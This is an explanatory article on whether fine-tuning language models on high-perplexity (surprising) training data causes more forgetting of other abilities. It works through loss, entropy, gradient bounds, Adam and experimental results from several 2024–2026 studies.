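# Does fine-tuning a language model on high-perplexity data damage its abilities more than low-perplexity data?

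## What do perplexity and capability degradation mean in fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller body of text, usually to make it better at one kind of work, such as writing code or answering medical questions. This can make the model worse at other tasks. For example, a model fine-tuned on Python may become worse at arithmetic, even though the new data had nothing to do with arithmetic. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or capability degradation.

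One proposed explanation is that the damage from fine-tuning depends on how predictable the new text is to the model. Perplexity is the usual measure of this unpredictability. A language model assigns a probability to every word of a text, and some texts contain many words with probabilities near zero. According to this explanation, those words change the model's weights most during training and so cause most of the damage, and leaving them out should preserve the model's other abilities. Experiments from 2025 and 2026, mostly on fairly small models, have produced conflicting results, and comparing them requires some care with terms.

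### Token loss and perplexity

A language model uses the tokens so far, which are words or parts of words, to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. In training, the token loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is 0.82 if that token is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". The loss is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

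Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. For a single token it is simply 1 divided by the probability. For a text of N tokens the losses come first, then their average, then the exponential:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p)

Here p is the probability of each token given all the tokens before it. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives the same formula. The experiments in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) are central to this subject, but the paper prints the formula without the logarithm and with the minus sign outside the exponential. This is an error, because it would make every perplexity negative, and the averages the paper reports are all above 1.

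Suppose a model reads a request to describe lunch and then the answer "The soup was too hot". Each word is one token, and the probabilities are invented. The last row replaces "hot" with a very unlikely word.

| Token | Probability | Token loss | Perplexity of the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 |
| soup | 0.25 | 1.39 | 4 |
| was | 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.25 |
| too | 0.4 | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| hot | 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 |
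| geological (instead of "hot") | 0.0005 | 7.60 | 2,000 |

With "hot", the sentence has an average loss of 0.78 and a perplexity of 2.2. With "geological", the average loss rises to 2.16 and the perplexity to 8.7, about four times as high, although the other four words are the same. "Geological" accounts for 70% of the total loss.

### Entropy

Token loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Entropy measures how spread out the model's prediction is across the whole vocabulary: H = −Σ P(v) log P(v), summed over every token v.

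A model that is confident in a wrong token can have the same perplexity as one that is uncertain. Suppose two models each give the right token a probability of 0.05, so both have a token loss of 3.0 and a perplexity of 20. The first gives the remaining 0.95 to a single wrong token, so its entropy is 0.2. The second spreads its probability equally over twenty tokens, including the right one, which gives an entropy of 3.0.

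In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) call a training token a confident conflict when the model gives it a low probability and the model's prediction has low entropy. In their example, the training answer uses "truncated icosahedron" for something the model would call a "ball". They argue that probability alone is not enough to identify these conflicts, because a low value can also mean that the model hasn't yet learned something. They set the cutoffs by rank, and in a pilot experiment they counted a token as a conflict if it was in the bottom 15% of their data for both probability and entropy.

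### Supervised fine-tuning, LoRA and masking

Jurafsky and Martin divide the making of a modern model into stages. Pretraining runs next-token prediction over enormous amounts of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues with the same loss on prompts paired with good answers, and preference alignment then trains the model towards answers that people preferred. Anyone who has the weights can add another round of SFT afterwards, and most studies of forgetting examine this later round. Wu and colleagues, for instance, start from models that already follow instructions, such as Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 IT 2B, with about eight and two billion weights. For a prompt x and an example answer y, training lowers the sum of the token losses over the answer:

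L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The example answers may be ground-truth data, which are the dataset's own reference answers, often written by people. Or they may be self-generated, meaning the same model generated them before training on them, or off-model, meaning a different model generated them.

Training goes in steps. At each step a program computes the loss on a small batch of examples, finds the gradient (the direction in which changing the weights would raise that loss fastest) and moves the weights a little the opposite way. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, write the basic step as

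new weights = old weights − η × gradient

where η is the learning rate. The weight update, in the sense that matters for forgetting, is the total difference between the weights after training and before. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, describe the two extremes. At a learning rate of zero the model learns nothing and forgets nothing, while a large one may teach the new task but carry the weights far enough to harm older abilities.

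Full-weight fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + ΔW, where ΔW is the product of two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while two thin matrices of rank 8 have 65,536 in total. The choice of method could affect capability degradation. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that LoRA can only strengthen or weaken circuits the model already has, while full-weight training might overwrite them permanently.

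Masking leaves chosen tokens out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them but still reads them as context for later tokens. In Hugging Face's library, a user masks a token by setting the target at its position to −100. Wu and colleagues mask every ground-truth token whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, with 2.5 as their standard choice, and they compute those perplexities with the original model before training begins. A perplexity of 2.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.4, so even mildly surprising tokens are masked. In the lunch example, the rule would mask "soup" as well as "geological".

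### Measuring what a model has lost

To measure forgetting, researchers pick tasks that the fine-tuning was not meant to change and test the model on them before and after. These are the non-target tasks, and the one the data is meant to teach is the target task. Wu and colleagues train on short Python problems, for example, and then test on mathematics, science questions and database queries. They report two relative changes, where a is the score on a task:

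TI = (a after − a before) / a before, on the target task

BWT = the average of (a after − a before) / a before, over the non-target tasks

TI stands for task improvement. BWT is short for backward transfer, and a negative value means forgetting.

Other groups report changes in percentage points. Joshi and colleagues subtract the original model's average score from the fine-tuned model's, over nine categories that range from code generation to refusing harmful requests. Prashant and colleagues average the point changes on four general benchmarks. These point changes can differ considerably from BWT for the same model. If a model falls from 80 to 72 on one benchmark and from 20 to 16 on another, the average point change is −6, but the BWT is −15%, the average of a 10% loss and a 20% loss. Models with low starting scores can therefore show large BWT losses after modest drops in points.

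Forgetting can be measured in ways other than benchmark accuracy. In their theoretical work, Prashant and colleagues define it as a rise in the model's loss on its old tasks, which can happen before any answer changes from right to wrong. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines it as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, which, read literally, includes harmless changes. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) counts any systematic drift that harms a model's abilities, default behaviour or reliability. It grades relative declines as none (up to 1%), minor (up to 5%), moderate (up to 10%), major (up to 20%) or catastrophic (above 20%). It supports broad testing with the example of an 80-billion-parameter model trained on legal data. The model kept its scores on standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%, so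 a finding of no forgetting applies only to the benchmarks a study ran.

A single target score can also fail to distinguish learning a task's format from learning its subject, so a method that teaches only the format may appear to teach the subject. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) separates the two by training models on a mixture of facts they already know well and facts they do not know. Accuracy on the known facts shows how well the model has learned the format, and accuracy on the unknown facts shows whether it has learned anything new. Accuracy on a separate set of known facts, kept out of training, shows what it has retained.

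### What a perplexity figure refers to

Studies report perplexity both for single tokens and for whole datasets, but a dataset's average doesn't show how perplexity varies between tokens. The sentence ending in "geological" has a perplexity of 8.7, with one very improbable word among four ordinary ones. Five words with a probability of about 0.115 each would have the same perplexity and no outlier. If the damage comes from rare high-perplexity tokens, the dataset average is a poor guide to it. A correlation between average perplexity and forgetting across datasets therefore tests a different claim from an experiment that masks individual tokens.

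Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text. An answer that one model wrote is usually predictable to that model but may be much less predictable to another. Comparing perplexities between models is risky because, as Jurafsky and Martin warn, perplexity is very sensitive to how each model splits text into tokens. Perplexity also depends on the amount of context. Hugging Face computes a perplexity of 19.44 for one model on one test text, and 16.44 for the same model and text when the model is given more preceding words for each prediction.

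Perplexity changes during training. Fine-tuning aims to make the example answers more probable, so their loss falls, and a token that had a probability of 0.01 at the start may be easy to predict after a few hundred steps. Wu and colleagues base their masks on the original model's perplexities and keep them fixed. Prashant and colleagues use the current loss instead, which is typically highest early in the run. "High-perplexity data" may therefore mean data with high perplexity under the original model or under the partly trained one.

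### Why a text can be surprising

A low probability doesn't reveal its cause, which is often style. Wu and colleagues compared a reference solution to an algebra problem with one by Llama 3 8B Instruct. The reference begins by calling the roots of a quadratic a and b, while the model's solution calls them r₁ and r₂ and cites Vieta's formulas. The algebra that follows is much the same, but the reference contains more tokens to which the model gave low probability.

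Text can also have high perplexity because it contains new information. Prashant and colleagues train models on biographical facts about 200 invented authors, which the models could not have learned to predict from earlier training, and on instructions in Galician, which is scarce in most training data. In both cases, the unpredictable tokens are much of what the model is supposed to learn.

A text can also be surprising because it is wrong. If a mislabelled example gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a competent model will assign "Sydney" a low probability. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several such difficulties: the model may lack the background an example depends on, the example may contradict what the model learned in pretraining, or the training examples may contradict one another.

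Finally, text can have high perplexity because it is random. If numbers from 100 to 999 are drawn fairly and each is one token, no model can average a perplexity below 900 on them, because the only thing to learn is that all the numbers are equally likely. The LessWrong post *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* uses lists of three-digit numbers as training data because they can have high perplexity without containing prose whose style a model could copy.

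Entropy separates some of these cases but not all of them. The model's prediction is spread out before a random number and confident before the false capital. It is also confident before "truncated icosahedron", which may be an accurate name for the ball in question. When text conflicts with a confident prediction, the prediction may be wrong rather than the text.

### The question

Does higher perplexity cause more forgetting when the target task and training recipe are held fixed, or is it only correlated with the actual cause?

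The training recipe (learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data, LoRA or full weights) has to stay fixed because it can change the outcome by itself. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller learning rate alone substantially reduces the loss of general abilities, and Joshi and colleagues obtained similar gains on a new task with very different amounts of forgetting. A learning rate that suits one dataset may be too high for another, so the fairest comparisons use several shared recipes.

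It is harder to tell whether perplexity causes the damage or only accompanies the cause. Replacing human answers with a model's own lowers their perplexity, but it also changes the wording and perhaps the order of the reasoning, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* treats perplexity as one of four rival explanations, alongside imitation of a weaker teacher, random disturbance of the weights and a shift into a style of reasoning that the model handles badly. Masking high-perplexity tokens is closer to a clean test because the text stays the same, but it leaves the model fewer tokens to learn from, so a proper comparison has to mask as many tokens at random. Training on the number lists is another test, since it should also do harm if perplexity itself is the cause.

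## Why would surprising tokens change a model's weights more?

Leaving out high-perplexity tokens makes sense as a protection only if those tokens change the weights more than other tokens do. The usual reasoning is that a surprising token has a high loss, which produces a large gradient and therefore a large weight update, which damages other abilities. Calculus confirms that surprising tokens produce larger gradients than predictable ones, but it also shows that the gradients from extremely surprising tokens are hardly any larger than those from moderately surprising ones.

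### The gradient at the model's output

At each position in a text, the last layer of a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the score of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If token y came next, the loss is −log p(y), which is the same as

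L = −z(y) + log Σ exp(z(u))

The derivative of the second term with respect to z(v) is p(v), and the first term adds −1 only for token y, the token that came next. So the gradient with respect to the scores is the list of predicted probabilities minus a "one-hot" target, a list with a 1 for y and a 0 for every other token. A training step raises y's score in proportion to 1 − p(y) and lowers every other token's score in proportion to its predicted probability.

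Take the toy vocabulary for "So long and thanks for", in the order "all", "the", "your", "that". If "that" comes next, the gradient is (0.44, 0.33, 0.15, −0.92), with a length of 1.08. If "all" comes next, it is (−0.56, 0.33, 0.15, 0.08), with a length of 0.67. The loss is about three times as high for "that", but the gradient is only 1.6 times as long.

In general, the squared length of this gradient is

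(1 − p)² + the sum of the squared probabilities of all the other tokens

The other tokens' probabilities sum to 1 − p. The sum of their squares is largest when one token has all of that probability, and the length is then √2 × (1 − p). When many tokens share it equally, the length is close to 1 − p.

| Probability of the right token | Where the rest of the probability is | Loss | Perplexity | Gradient length |
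|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | one rival | 0.11 | 1.11 | 0.141 |
| 0.5 | one rival | 0.69 | 2 | 0.707 |
| 0.01 | one rival | 4.61 | 100 | 1.400 |
| 0.0001 | one rival | 9.21 | 10,000 | 1.414 |
| 0.01 | 99 tokens with 0.01 each | 4.61 | 100 | 0.995 |

The loss has no upper limit, but the gradient can never be longer than √2, about 1.414. When a token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, perplexity less than doubles, but the gradient becomes five times as long. From 0.01 to 0.0001, perplexity rises a hundredfold and the gradient grows by only 1%. The rest of the prediction also matters, as the last row shows. At the same perplexity, the gradient is about 40% longer when the model confidently predicted a different token than when the token was one of many equally likely ones.

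The ceiling exists because two effects cancel. The slope of the logarithm is 1/p, which is very large for a rare token. But a rare token's probability responds weakly to its score, at a rate of p(1 − p), and multiplying the two rates gives 1 − p.

The factor 1/p does appear in the literature, but it is easy to misread. *InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the SFT gradient as though the model generated answers itself and received a reward of 1/p whenever it produced the training answer. For a token with a probability of 0.0001, the reward is 10,000, but the model would produce that token only once in 10,000 tries, so the expected weight is 1, as it is for every other token.

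In the lunch sentence, "geological" had a probability of 0.0005 and accounted for 70% of the loss. If the rest of the probability is spread in a similar way at each word, it accounts for only about a third of the summed gradient lengths. Its perplexity is 2,000 and that of "soup" is 4, but its gradient is only a third longer. Perplexity therefore greatly overstates the size of the rarest tokens' gradients. At the perplexity of 2.5 that Wu and colleagues use as their masking threshold, where the probability is 0.4, a token already has 60% of the greatest gradient length possible when the remaining probability is spread the same way.

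### From the scores to the weights

Fine-tuning changes weights, and scores change only as a result. The link between them is the Jacobian, a matrix J that records how much each score changes when each weight changes slightly. By the chain rule,

gradient for the weights = Jᵀ × (probabilities − one-hot target)

J differs from one context to another, so two tokens with equally long score gradients can have quite different effects on the weights.

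The relation is exact in the output layer, which multiplies a list of numbers h, the model's internal summary of the text so far, by a weight matrix to get the scores. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) gives the matrix's gradient as the score gradient times h. For a single token, the length of the matrix's gradient is therefore the length of the score gradient times the length of h.

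Earlier layers receive only part of the score gradient, because h has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens. In one model trained for *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026), the output layer turns 4,096 numbers into 49,152 scores. The gradient passes back through the same matrix, which cancels the part lying in at least 45,056 of the 49,152 dimensions. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, Godey and Artzi found that the cancelled part had 95–99% of the full gradient's length. Because perpendicular lengths combine as squares, the surviving part still has about 14–31% of the full length. Godey and Artzi believe this compression makes training much less efficient, but Murugan tested small models and found that harm unproven, partly because the cancelled part still trains the output layer. Either way, the length of the score gradient does not carry over directly to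 the earlier weights. If surprising tokens lose a larger or smaller share of their gradient than predictable ones, their relative effect on those weights changes.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, studied the same question in reinforcement learning. In the method they use, a model writes several answers to a question and a program scores them. Training then raises the probabilities of tokens in answers that scored above the group's average and lowers those in the others. Each token's gradient is multiplied by a weight w, which is roughly how far its answer was above or below that average. They prove that the gradient with respect to the activations of any layer (the numbers the layer passes on) has a length between

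A × |w| × √(N/(N − 1)) × (1 − p) and B × |w| × √2 × (1 − p)

where N is the size of the vocabulary. A and B are products of the smallest and largest factors by which the later layers can stretch a vector.

The upper limit is sound under the paper's assumptions. The proof of the lower limit has a gap because it assumes that no gradient can vanish as it passes back through a layer, and some do vanish at the output layer. Both limits also concern activations, while forgetting depends on weights. However, in the same paper's measurements of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model training on logic puzzles, the gradient over all the weights was roughly proportional to 1 − p.

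Yang and colleagues also tested what these gradients do by comparing a full update with one that trained only on tokens with probabilities below 0.25 and one that trained only on tokens above 0.75. Training on the low-probability tokens alone produced nearly the same pattern of probability changes as the full update. It even changed the probabilities of the high-probability tokens more than training on those tokens did. Of the tokens above 0.75 that a full update should have made more likely, slightly under half became more likely. This is good evidence that training on surprising tokens has side effects on other predictions, although the affected tokens came from the same puzzles and not from an older task.

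### What carries over to supervised fine-tuning

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*, point out that the SFT gradient has the same form as the reinforcement learning gradient with the weight w fixed at 1. The limits on gradient length therefore apply to SFT too.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training text, so when it gives a token a probability of 0.01, it picks that token about one time in a hundred. A fine-tuning dataset can contain such tokens at any rate, and SFT tries to make all of them more likely. This should produce larger gradients, and Huang and colleagues found them when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Over the first 25 steps, the gradient length averaged 5.31 with SFT and 0.18 with reinforcement learning. Between steps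 100 and 200, it averaged 1.78 with SFT and 0.12 with reinforcement learning.

That thirtyfold gap exaggerates the effect of probability, because positive and negative weights partly cancel in reinforcement learning. In a variant from the same paper that gives a closer comparison, one of every eight answers began with part of a DeepSeek-R1 solution, which the model completed. Over the first 25 steps, the average gradient length was 0.44 when training included the DeepSeek-R1 tokens and 0.23 when it left them out.

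When Huang and colleagues ranked the tokens in the borrowed text by entropy, the top 20% contributed 77.7% of the total gradient and the top half contributed 98.0%. The lowest 20% left almost nothing to correct, because the model's most likely token matched the solution 99.9% of the time, with an average probability of 0.9997.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) takes the opposite view, that easy tokens outweigh hard ones. Its formula gives the average easy token a much larger gradient than the average hard token. This cannot be right for the gradient with respect to the model's output scores, which is at most 0.014 for a token with a probability of 0.99. Easy tokens could still outweigh hard ones if there were enough of them, but it would take about a hundred tokens at 0.99, with gradients all pointing in the same direction, to match one token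 with a probability near zero.

### From a large gradient to forgetting

Prashant and colleagues take the argument as far as forgetting itself, measured as the rise in old-task loss over a single training step. Their theorem is

rise in old-task loss ≤ C₁ × η × √L + C₂ × η² × L

where η is again the learning rate, L is the average loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. When the learning rate is small enough, the second term hardly matters, and forgetting per step is at most about a constant times η√L.

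The theorem applies to plain gradient descent on a model with a softmax output. It assumes that the inputs and weights stay bounded during training, and that the functions inside the network have bounded slope and curvature. Under these assumptions, a constant M limits how strongly the weights can affect the scores, a constant G limits the gradient of any answer's log-probability, and a constant H limits the curvature of that log-probability. The proof has four steps.

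1. The average rise in old-task loss cannot be greater than the largest change in log-probability for any single old-task answer.
2. A Taylor expansion expresses that change as η times the dot product of two gradients, the old answer's and the batch's, plus a curvature term. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. If g is the length of the batch gradient, the change is therefore at most ηGg + ½η²Hg².
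3. For one token, the gradient for the weights is at most M times as long as the score gradient. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result relating two measures of the distance between probability distributions, shows that the score gradient is at most √(2 × loss).
4. The length of an average gradient is at most the average of the lengths, and an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. So g is at most M√(2L). Putting this into the expression from step 2 gives the theorem, with C₁ = √2GM and C₂ = HM².

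An upper bound like this limits the worst case, but it does not show that a high-loss batch will cause forgetting, or cause more of it than a low-loss batch. A step that improves every old task also satisfies the inequality. Prashant and colleagues say they have not shown that the bound is tight. They use it to motivate a schedule that lowers the learning rate when the loss is high, and that schedule can work in practice even if the bound is not tight.

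The proof's bound is also imprecise for the least probable tokens. In step 3, √(2 × loss) is 1.18 for a token with a probability of 0.5, whose score gradient is at most 0.71. For a token with a probability of 0.0001, √(2 × loss) is 4.29, but the score gradient is still at most 1.41. The inequality in the proof makes the bound keep growing with the loss even though the gradient levels off. Using the exact gradient would limit g to √2 × M × the average of 1 − p, which also levels off.

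For a given average loss, the exact gradient puts a lower limit on weight changes from a few extremely surprising tokens than from many mildly surprising ones. For example, two batches of 100 tokens can each have an average loss of 0.92. In the first, every token has a probability of 0.4. In the second, ten tokens have a probability of 0.0001 and the model predicts the other 90 almost perfectly. The theorem gives both batches the same bound, but the limit from the exact gradient is six times lower for the second batch, because its average of 1 − p is 0.1 instead of 0.6.

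### The direction of the gradient

Step 2 of the proof replaces a dot product with a product of lengths, and this discards the angle between the two gradients. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the change in old-task loss is approximately

−η × (length of old-task gradient) × (length of batch gradient) × cos(angle between them)

If the two gradients point the same way, training on the new data improves performance on the old tasks. If they are perpendicular, it has no effect at this level of approximation, however long the batch gradient is. Forgetting requires the gradients to point in opposing directions. Training on a mildly surprising digit could therefore damage arithmetic even if training on a more surprising Galician word, which has a longer gradient, does not.

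The length of an update step matters more if earlier training has left the model near a minimum of its old-task loss. The old-task gradient is then close to zero, so the change in that loss depends mainly on the curvature term. This term grows with the square of the step's length, so doubling the step in a given direction quadruples the damage. Direction still matters because the loss curves sharply in some directions and is nearly flat in others.

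Gradients at the start of a fine-tuning run can accurately predict the effects of small weight changes and still be a poor guide to what the model will eventually forget. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA and tracked the gap in log-probability between the right answer to a question and its strongest rival. A linear model based on small test changes to the weights predicted changes in this gap with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 in its main validation runs. But five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on the linear model failed on new data. In the smallest language model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the linear model.

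### Averaging and clipping

A training step uses the average gradient over a batch. In a batch of 4,000 tokens, each token's gradient is divided by 4,000, so a single very surprising token has little effect. The combined effect of many surprising tokens depends on whether their gradients point in a similar direction.

Random numbers are the clearest example of surprising tokens that don't change a model's weights more. Once a model has learned that all 900 three-digit numbers are equally likely, each one still has a loss of 6.8 and a score gradient with a length of about 1. But the gradients cancel in expectation, because each number comes up exactly as often as the model predicts. For 1,000 independent numbers, the average gradient is typically about 3% as long as a single one. The theorem's bound stays high for as long as training continues, since the loss can't fall any further. Gradients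 do add up when surprising tokens follow a consistent pattern, for example if every reference solution calls the roots of an equation a and b where the model would write r₁ and r₂.

Many training programs also clip the gradient, which means that if its length exceeds a threshold, they shrink it to the threshold. With a threshold of 1, a gradient of length 5.31 shrinks more than fivefold. Clipping limits the influence of one high-loss batch relative to other batches, but it doesn't change the balance between tokens within a batch, because the gradient keeps the same direction.

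### Adam

The argument so far assumes plain gradient descent, in which a gradient twice as long produces a step twice as long. Most fine-tuning of language models uses Adam or its close relative AdamW, for which this is not true. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for each weight: m, of its recent gradients, and v, of their squares. The step for each weight is

η × m / (√v + ε)

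where ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every gradient by ten multiplies both m and √v by ten, and the step stays the same. A dataset that produces gradients ten times as long throughout training therefore need not produce longer steps at all. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers plain gradient descent while their experiments use AdamW.

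This may explain an odd result in their paper. They repeated the training on invented authors with different clipping thresholds. The benchmark changes are averages in percentage points.

| Maximum gradient length | Qwen3-4B: accuracy on new facts | Qwen3-4B: change on benchmarks | Llama 3 8B: accuracy on new facts | Llama 3 8B: change on benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
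| 0.1 | 82.3% | −8.4 | 83.0% | −10.1 |
| 0.01 | 81.8% | −8.3 | 82.5% | −8.5 |
| 0.001 | 71.8% | −7.1 | 78.0% | −3.6 |
| 0.0001 | 58.5% | −4.6 | 62.8% | −0.4 |

Cutting the maximum gradient length a hundredfold, from 1 to 0.01, barely affected learning or forgetting, though it should have made a large difference if gradient length drove forgetting directly. Once the threshold is low enough to clip every step, lowering it further only rescales all the gradients, and Adam undoes the rescaling unless the gradients are so small that ε matters. Spread evenly over four billion weights, a gradient of length 0.01 is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per weight, well above the default ε. At a length of 0.001 it is about the same size as ε, and at 0.0001 it is well below. This is a rough estimate because real gradients are far from even, but both models do start learning less at about that point.

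Sudden surprises can still produce large steps. Kingma and Ba show that a weight whose gradient has always been zero can move further than usual when a gradient finally arrives. With their default settings, that step can reach about 3.2 times the learning rate. The running average m then fades over roughly ten steps, so if no other gradient follows, the weight keeps moving and travels about 32 times the learning rate in total. Neither figure depends on the gradient's size, as long as it is well above ε, so a token with a perplexity of 4 would move such a weight as far as one with a perplexity of 2,000.

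For weights with regular gradients, Adam's updates depend more on the gradients' consistency than on their size. When a weight's gradients keep the same sign, the ratio of m to √v approaches 1 and the weight moves by the full learning rate at each step, even if the gradients are tiny. When they alternate between large positive and large negative values, m stays near zero and the weight hardly moves. Adam should therefore make small updates when the data is random numbers, and full-sized updates when it has a small but persistent difference in style.

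Surprising tokens still clearly have more influence on the direction of a step, because the program averages the gradients across the batch before Adam rescales them. Suppose one surprising token contributes 0.9 to a weight's gradient and five predictable tokens contribute −0.1 each. The sum is 0.4, so the weight moves in the direction that lowers the surprising token's loss and raises the loss of the other five. Adam then rescales the step without changing its direction.

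Masking the surprising tokens leaves smaller gradients, but Adam divides by their typical size, which makes the steps longer again. Unless the remaining gradients largely cancel, the weights may therefore change about as much as before, contrary to the simple argument, but in a direction determined by the more predictable tokens.

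## Do models forget less when trained on text they already find likely?

Researchers can test the perplexity explanation by training copies of one model on different answers to the same questions. If surprising tokens cause the damage, a copy trained on answers the model already finds likely should forget less. Most experiments have found this, with some clear exceptions. But the low-perplexity answers also differed in other ways, so the cause remains uncertain.

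### Early work on familiar answers

In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) trained two chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, on up to 1,000 questions at a time. They trained some copies on the human answers that came with the questions and others on answers by GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. The machine-written answers were much more predictable to both models, which usually learned the target task better from them.

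The difference in forgetting was sometimes large. Llama 2 originally solved 35.0% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It solved 13.2% after training on human answers to common-sense questions, but 37.9% after training on GPT-4's answers to the same questions. Model-written answers had no advantage when the training questions were algebra problems. Llama 2 then solved 36.0% of GSM8K after training on human answers, 35.0% after training on GPT-4's and 31.7% after training on Claude's.

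Ren and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of wording by having GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers, then comparing versions with lower and higher perplexity. They measured how well models learned the target task, not how much they forgot. The lower-perplexity version gave better results in all 12 comparisons. Mistral, for example, scored 30.3% on algebra when trained on answers with a perplexity of 2.10, and 23.1% when trained on answers with a perplexity of 4.66. However, Claude's six lower-perplexity results are identical to the results for its original answers, so the comparison was apparently between originals and paraphrases. Paraphrasing can introduce mistakes and awkward reasoning as well as unusual words.

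Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) studied forgetting more directly in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. In their method, the model is given each question with its reference answer, writes its own version of the answer, and then trains on that version. For mathematics problems, a program checks the final result and substitutes the reference answer if the result differs from the reference.

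They trained Llama 2 7B on examples of calling software tools. Its GSM8K score fell from 29.4% to 21.5% when it was trained on the reference answers, but fell only to 29.1% when it was trained on its own rewritten versions. On HumanEval, a programming test, its score fell from 13.4% to 9.8% with the reference answers and rose to 15.2% with the rewritten ones. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gap between 9.8% and 15.2% is nine problems. The model also learned to call tools slightly better from the rewritten answers.

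Rewriting didn't always prevent the damage. After training on GSM8K, the share of adversarial prompts that the model handled safely fell from 88.9% to 54.8% with the reference answers, and to 65.6% with the rewritten ones. Yang, Pang and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of answer and found that forgetting decreased as the share of rewritten answers rose. They attribute this to a smaller gap between the training data and what the model would normally write. This gap includes format and style, so their explanation is broader than perplexity.

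### The main comparison

Wu and colleagues compared three kinds of answer on two training sets. One contained only 374 of the short Python problems in MBPP, mentioned earlier, and the other was MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. The non-target tests were GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions), BIRD (database queries), and whichever of MBPP and MATH the model had not trained on. The main runs all used LoRA.

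The first kind of answer is the ground truth. The second, Rephrase, uses the rewriting method of Yang, Pang and colleagues and drops rewrites with wrong results. For the third, Self-Output, the model writes 32 answers to each problem without access to the reference answer, at a setting that favours its likelier tokens. A program discards answers that fail the problem's tests or reach the wrong final answer, then keeps the remaining answer with the lowest perplexity.

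In the table, BWT is the average relative change on the non-target tasks, and TI is the relative change on the target task. The perplexities are those of Llama 3 8B.

| Training answers | Average perplexity | Llama 3 8B: BWT | Llama 3 8B: TI | Gemma 2 2B: BWT | Gemma 2 2B: TI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ground truth | 4.83 | −34.7% | −2.2% | −38.2% | −21.8% |
| MBPP, Rephrase | 1.69 | −5.3% | −9.6% | −3.2% | −4.7% |
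| MBPP, Self-Output | 1.16 | +3.1% | +1.6% | −8.1% | +5.7% |
| MATH, ground truth | 2.45 | −14.1% | −17.8% | −36.7% | −22.8% |
| MATH, Rephrase | 2.11 | −1.1% | +4.8% | −14.1% | −28.8% |
| MATH, Self-Output | 1.34 | +0.3% | +9.6% | −1.7% | +9.1% |

Llama's results fit the perplexity explanation. Within each training set, the less surprising the answers were, the less the model forgot. Differences of a few percent could be noise, because the tests are small and the table doesn't show how much results varied across repeated runs, but a loss of 35% is far larger than that.

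Perplexity matches the order of the forgetting results better than their size. Rephrasing MATH lowered its average perplexity only from 2.45 to 2.11 but removed nearly all the forgetting. Rephrased MBPP had a lower perplexity than rephrased MATH, 1.69, and caused more forgetting. A few answers with very high perplexity may have pulled up the average for rephrased MATH. Its perplexities have a variance of 9.28, against 0.81 for the ground truth, so the typical rephrased answer may have been much more predictable than the average.

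On MBPP, Gemma forgot more with Self-Output than with Rephrase, even though Self-Output should have the lowest perplexity because the method selects for it. Recalculating BWT from the paper's raw scores gives −7.0% for Self-Output and −5.3% for Rephrase, a smaller difference than the paper reports but in the same direction.

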